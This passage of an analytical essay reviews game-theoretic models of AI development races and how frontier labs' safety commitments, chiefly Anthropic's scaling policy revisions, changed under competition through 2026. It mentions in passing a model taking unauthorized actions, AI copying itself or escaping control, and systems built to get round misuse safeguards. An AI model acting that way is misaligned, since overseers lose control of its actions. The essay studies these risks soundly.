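So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose a level of 0.8 in this second case, its rival could win with a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it expects if the leader wins.

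This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a bigger lead leaves more room for caution. But halving the enmity between rivals helps as much as doubling the lead, and they could reduce it by sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

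| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team's corner-cutting matters only if that team wins. With five teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Adding teams makes the race safer only when each team knows just its own capability and capability does much more than cutting corners to help a team win. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

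In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information is dangerous because it reveals close races, in which the leader has to cut safety to stay in front. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* is more favourable to openness, because rivals who can see each other's capability may also learn that they are far apart and compete less. In its model, public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage settles who wins. The two models disagree partly because they differ in how decisive they assume the race to be, and in the Armstrong model the highest score always wins.

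### When two labs would rather slow down

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow with the gap.

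A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's capability at a lower rate, *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at *α − β*. If both advance only as fast as safety work, profits grow more slowly, at *g(α − β)*, but there is no risk.

Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. A stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows at rate *q* is worth 1/(*r − q*) today, and a constant hazard *λ* reduces its value in the same way as extra discounting. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, this gives:

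*value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))*

*value of racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)*

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means:

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by waiting for safety. If the hazard rises during the race, *λ* is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3, safety advances at half of racing speed and *λ* is 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium. If the firms are tied, one firm slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. A firm with a small lead could avoid danger for a while by waiting for its rival to catch up. But Fudenberg and Koh calculate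 that if the rival never stops racing, waiting is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than racing.

With these numbers, firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard is below 0.5, and perpetual racing remains an equilibrium unless the hazard is above 1. Between those values, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This gives some support to labs that say they would slow down if their rivals did.

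Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But it also makes racing less dangerous, because the gap between capability and safety grows more slowly. When the hazard is proportional to the gap, the growth lost by pacing and the danger added by racing shrink together, so racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, this happens whenever each unit of gap adds less than 4 to the hazard.

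Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models. Firms can sustain pacing because each would respond to cheating by racing, but if a firm can conceal a new model until release, its rival responds late and the cheater keeps the lead it has gained. In the example, let one unit of time be how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, 0.38 if it takes a quarter of a unit and 0.41 if it takes a whole unit. Honest pacing is still worth 0.40, so pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units. If the hazard is high enough, however, firms will pace no matter how long the delay is.

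Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. This conflicts with the older model's finding that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in that model can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to enforce restraint. Publishing capabilities might therefore do harm if there is no prospect of mutual restraint.

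### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At each moment the hazard rate is:

*hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

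Here *h* is the state risk of having models at the current capability level, and *k* × speed is the transition risk of training stronger ones. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36.

Slowing down exposes the world to state risk for longer, but it also means that researchers know more about safety when each new model arrives. If safety knowledge did not grow, slowing down would only add exposure, so neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

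Gan compares three racing labs with labs that follow a common rule. Under the rule, every lab devotes the same share of its compute to capability research, and that share is chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff. Every lab spends 5% of its compute on safety.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
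| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Despite the tiny share for research under the common rule, progress continues because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months, each lab would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start. The third row is closer to the one- to two-year delay Amodei hopes for, and it leaves the risk close to even.

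The 18 months and the 75% for the racing labs are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The judgement that a regime of safety cases would cut the risk from 75% to 40% comes from the same example. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and uses the 40% to work out how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that delay makes AI safer.

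The calculated 6% depends on these assumptions. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't account for labs choosing to spend half their compute on research.

### The prize and the shared danger

Besides ordinary impatience, labs in Gan's model have two reasons to race. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and each lab considers only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin them all.

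A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard over the takeoff by enough. For *N* racing labs, the required reduction is:

*N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

The monthly discount rate *r* is 0.25%. The contest's sensitivity *κ* is 7.5%, so each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about that much. The prize is a share *π* of the industry's value, here half. With three labs, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the month for only 0.25%, because moving together doesn't change any lab's chance of winning.

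In Gan's model, the contest looks like the main cause of the race. If being early no longer helped a lab win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. But the contest's share depends on which change is made first. If each lab first had to count the full damage from its own speed, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. Its large role also partly reflects Gan's choice of *κ*, which was set to make labs spend half their compute on research.

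Both causes would disappear if labs published every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for all of them equally, so the labs would slow to the common rule's pace without being required to. Plan A's publication requirement might bring part of this benefit, though publication would come with delays and labs would keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

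### Why more safety research may not be enough

Governments might find it easier to require more safety research than to limit speed. Gan models this policy by making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, instead of 5%, while letting it choose its own speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1%.

The common rule does nearly all the work, since it gives a risk of 5.8% even when labs spend only 5% on safety. Safety knowledge in the model depends more on time than on compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated chips, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

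*rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)*

Multiplying the share by five therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. Labs also respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which shortens the takeoff from 18 months to about 16. In those 16 months they learn as much about safety as they would have in 26 months at the old rate, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

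The labs' response is the smaller part of the problem. In a related test, Gan doubles the productivity of safety research. The risk would fall from 75% to 32% if labs kept their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 44%. The extra speed cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement, so better safety research still helps a good deal.

Some of the model's assumptions make the result look worse than it might be. Labs can devote 75% of their compute to research and 25% to safety, leaving none for customers, only because the model ignores customer revenue during the takeoff. More importantly, the model assumes that better AI models make capability research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff but don't speed up safety research. If automated researchers can speed up safety work too, a larger safety share could achieve much more than Gan finds.

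Even so, the result is a reason for caution about rules that cover only safety effort. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so in the model it wouldn't slow the race.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs slows down and the other two adjust.

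| Research share at the lab that slows down | Rivals' response (50% before) | Chance of catastrophe | If all three labs did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the lab that nearly stops cuts the risk by 18 percentage points. This is a large reduction, though only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Most of it follows from the assumption that each lab creates a third of the danger. If the rivals carried on at full speed, removing almost all of one lab's third would cut the risk from 75% to about 61%.

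In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so it stays the same if one of the firms tied for the lead drops out. Which model is more realistic depends on the kind of accident. Each additional lab adds another chance that carelessness lets an AI system escape control. But if the main danger is reaching a certain level of capability at all, the leading lab determines when that happens.

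The models also differ on how rivals would respond if one lab slowed down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, possibly leaving everyone better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by easing off if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

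### Whether more competitors make it worse

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

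Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions. A limit on compute could therefore reduce safety in a small industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see possible benefits in mergers and in a cautious public project that competes with the private labs.

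Fragmentation is also dangerous in the main version of Gan's model. With two labs instead of three, the takeoff lasts almost 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. Gan assumes here that adding a lab doesn't in itself add danger at a given speed. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

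*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion a year before Polborn co-wrote the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the earlier model, players compete through an activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Fragmentation is harmful in the later model because firms can move resources from safety to speed, which they cannot do in the earlier one. The case for fewer labs is therefore strongest if competition mainly takes people and chips away from safety work. None of these models shows that going from five labs to four would help much in practice.

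### Whether greater danger deters a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bigger danger makes pacing easier. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a bigger danger makes no difference once a race is under way.

Two players in Tan's model are ready to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. The AI is safe with probability *p*. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each player *D*. With a prize of *V* and a deployment cost of *I*, the players' expected payoffs are:

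*first to deploy = pV − (1 − p)D − I*

*second = −(1 − p)D*

Players expect to lose the same amount from a catastrophe whether they go first or second, so that loss doesn't affect which they prefer. For example, if the AI is safe half the time, the prize is 100, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 200, the first player expects to lose 60 and the second expects to lose 100, so each would rather go first. If a catastrophe costs each player 400, the expected losses rise to 160 and 200, and going first is still better by 40.

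The result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy regardless, so a player who waits can't prevent the catastrophe and can only miss the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can hold back, so restraint can avoid the danger. The practical disagreement is therefore whether a lab that waits has good reason to expect its rival to wait too.

Tan also considers a player who believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and the rival's at 50%, its advantage from going first grows from 40 to 70 if a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and to 90 if the loss is 400. Such a player becomes more eager to be first as the the potential catastrophe gets worse. This resembles the argument for building frontier AI in order to make it safe, and Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples. The reasoning is sound for a lab that is in fact safer,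 but two labs can each believe they are safer than the other, and at least one must be wrong.

Sharing the benefits would weaken the incentive to race. In Tan's model, a second player who was sure of half the benefits would gain nothing by deploying first.

### What people did in an experimental race

The models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. It analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited online.

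Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| Own choice | Payment if the rival plays Safe | Payment if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

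The temptation to play Unsafe is strong even at 90%. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each receives 59. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, has only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99. But if both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect less than 7.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression estimates indicate that this group took more risks, though one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

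The results about competition come from analyses that the researchers chose afterwards. In the clearest result, which concerns imitation, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Differences between pairs might explain part of this, since the effect was smaller and only borderline significant when the analysis allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking.

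The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

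The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the danger in most of the formal models falls on everyone. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that they would gamble with a shared catastrophe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game in races with two to five players and found no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's move or to falling behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently could also change the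 models' choices, which may therefore reveal more about the prompt than about how AI systems would behave in a real race.

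## What labs have done with their safety commitments under competition

In the online race experiment, people tended to copy a rival's risky move. Labs have been able to copy each other's approach to safety commitments since 2023, when Anthropic became the first major lab to publish a frontier safety policy. As the race has tightened, they have weakened some kinds of promise, which suggests that competition lowers standards, but it may also raise them, because labs have adopted other kinds of promise after a rival introduced them.

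### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI safety levels, based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 2 model, such as Claude 2, could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be much use. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic had to have security in place to stop criminals from stealing a level 3 model before it trained one, and could release the model only if experts tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

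Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safeguards. To avoid a race to the bottom, it added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

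Anthropic kept the promise in later versions but loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits small lapses during the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote added in the October 2024 revision, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, though it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

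In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at level 3. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but when a lab narrows a requirement days before it has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the lab had come to a better view of the risk or found the requirement inconvenient.

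Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still included a commitment to pause training. A model that needed level 3 protection could run with temporary safeguards if they were equally strong. If even those were impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete it if the problem was security. The company would also pause training of any model at least as capable until it had met the security standard.

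### The February 2026 rewrite

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer whose models could automate AI research should be able to argue strongly that the models have no dangerous goals and that not even a leading state could steal them. But Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

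Anthropic described its reason for easing its safety restrictions as a collective action problem. It argued that if one lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is direct evidence for a race to the bottom, because the lab itself named competition as a cause.

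Three promises about rivals replaced the old one. The two that involve delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
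| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, delaying as needed |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that people worried about racing fear most. The first requires clear evidence that Anthropic has a lead, which it may seldom have, since Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The second lapses if a single rival is careless.

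Anthropic also assumes that restraint by one lab achieves little, though Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's lead to different conclusions on this point. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others didn't, had "not yet arisen". This means it gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer consider any lab's safety promises worth much. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answers this complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar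 ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did, and had said at most that the company would revise it as it learned what worked.

The documents support Karnofsky from October 2024, when the footnote about rivals appeared, but much less for the first year. The 2023 version had an exception for a reckless rogue state, which is very different from commercial rivals doing less on safety, and a footnote ruled out using other companies' risks as an excuse. People who joined or praised Anthropic in 2023 because of the promise had good reason to think the promise was firmer than it turned out to be.

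Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it clarified that it could pause even when none of the three promises required it to, and the July 8 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says it "would strongly consider" doing so. The company also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals create similar risks anyway, both the trust and the board must approve. This is a real check, but it allows a justification that the 2023 footnote ruled out.

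The July version also defines the threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, more narrowly. If compute and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if the pace would have halved without AI and AI's help only kept it at its old level. AI would then have doubled the speed of research, but the trend would be steady and might stay so. This definition makes sense for a threshold meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it also means that a lab could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing it.

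Anthropic has carried out some of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had activated part of it by the eve of its share sale in November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, fulfilled a promise to assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. The company also sets public goals, which it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that could find ways round its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did this in October, almost three months early. Such goals can produce useful work, but Anthropic chooses them, judges whether it has met them and can change them.

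### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main American rivals already had similar clauses. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers use them, and that whether it adopted the framework itself might depend on whether others adopted something similar. It described no procedure for deciding this.

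OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is more precise. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even then, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

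The two clauses differ mainly when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's wording, the safeguards stay unless the company can show that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it is free to proceed if it is uncertain. OpenAI's clause is stricter on paper, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition has been met, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to stop its leaders from overruling its internal safety advisers.

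Exceptions to the labs' safety policies spread at least as fast as the policies had, which complicates the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic added its footnote about rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind added its clause within four months, and OpenAI added its own within six. The labs may have copied one another or responded separately to the same pressure.

### Promises that gave way earlier

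OpenAI's best-known broken promise was its July 2023 pledge to give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, went on to co-found Safe Superintelligence.

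The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI already had. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, a fifth of its current compute will be 1.25% of the total two years later. It is also hard to say how much competition was to blame. Products and safety research needed the same scarce chips, but OpenAI was also recovering from its board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, which Sutskever had at first supported.

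The link to competition is clearer for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers, when it had once given them months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and one tester recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Shorter testing is not always worse, but automated checks mostly test for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

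Labs also released models before publishing the documents that describe their risks, or without publishing any. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

Legislators then turned part of this voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report on a new frontier model's risks by the time they release it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the labs' policies as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. However, SB 53 leaves most of a policy's content to the company, so a lab can still comply if it replaces a promise to pause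 with a promise to publish reports.

### What rivals copied, and why

The strongest case of imitation is the frontier safety policy. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic was the first major company to adopt it, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025.

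Amodei's account of hiring could explain the first two, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for the same researchers. But governments were also pressing labs to publish safety policies. Britain asked the leading labs to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced at the summit that it was preparing one. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the third, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened. The timing suggests that competition for staff had not been enough to get Meta and xAI to publish.

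Government pressure also had limits. Mistral, which is based in France and subject to European law, and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) made the same promise in Seoul. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. The summit promise seems to have had the most effect on companies that American researchers, journalists and legislators were already watching.

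Other practices began elsewhere, or at more than one lab at once. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2018. OpenAI published a long "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic now issues similar documents for its models. Outside testing for dangerous autonomy began at OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time, when the Alignment Research Center examined early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. This spread of good practice in several directions fits the general idea of a race to the top, but it fits less well with the claim that such a race works only if a careful lab is in front.

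The fastest recent example is the use of embedded evaluators. Amodei called for them in September 2026, and OpenAI promised the same day to admit them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with its own. But by then lab employees, the press and the White House were all calling for action, so hiring is unlikely to be the only reason the labs acted.

Labs have mostly copied safety measures that take staff time but hardly delay a model, such as writing a policy, publishing a model card or giving a few evaluators access. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause could have made a lab fall behind in the race. Its rivals made weaker promises at most, and Anthropic eventually dropped its own.

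### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to compare the labs. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The table also includes the overall scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

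| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score and grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 (D−) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 (D−) | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
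| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Over the year, every company graded in both editions improved except xAI. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points to 0.38, and its lead over Google DeepMind from 0.88 to 0.65, which is consistent with rivals catching up on good practice. But after the winter edition of December 2025, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and only Meta's rose, according to the institute's two-page summary. The indicators changed between editions, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points may mean little.

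The areas in which the companies scored well or badly matter more than the scores themselves. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers how well a company is prepared to keep control of very powerful AI. Labs can raise their information-sharing grades by publishing more, but improving on existential safety requires solutions that nobody has yet, and the panel called the industry's attempts "entirely inadequate".

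The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that they did so before governments had replaced those promises with anything durable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what Anthropic's policy allows, since the company must still explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, but the policy no longer forbids such a release outright.

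The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence and has condemned Anthropic by name, so it is not neutral. But its panel ranked Anthropic first, which makes the index hard to dismiss as an attack on the company. Anthropic, the lab with the best grades, also made the strongest promise and then withdrew it.

### What the November delay costs

Anthropic has slowed down voluntarily since the rewrite, though not consistently. On June 5, 2026, it called for a coordinated slowdown, and four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company went further that summer, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had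 to meet set security criteria before resuming its previous work.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the steps that Amodei announced on November 30, which did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited one model's use inside the company until it had done more testing.

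In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American labs are so close together. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half its lead. The staff moves may also set Anthropic back more than their number suggests, because the people come from the teams that build its models, and Nolan reports that they include several senior leaders.

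Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". If that research recovered a third of the lost time, the net delay would be four weeks. Customers still have access to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9.

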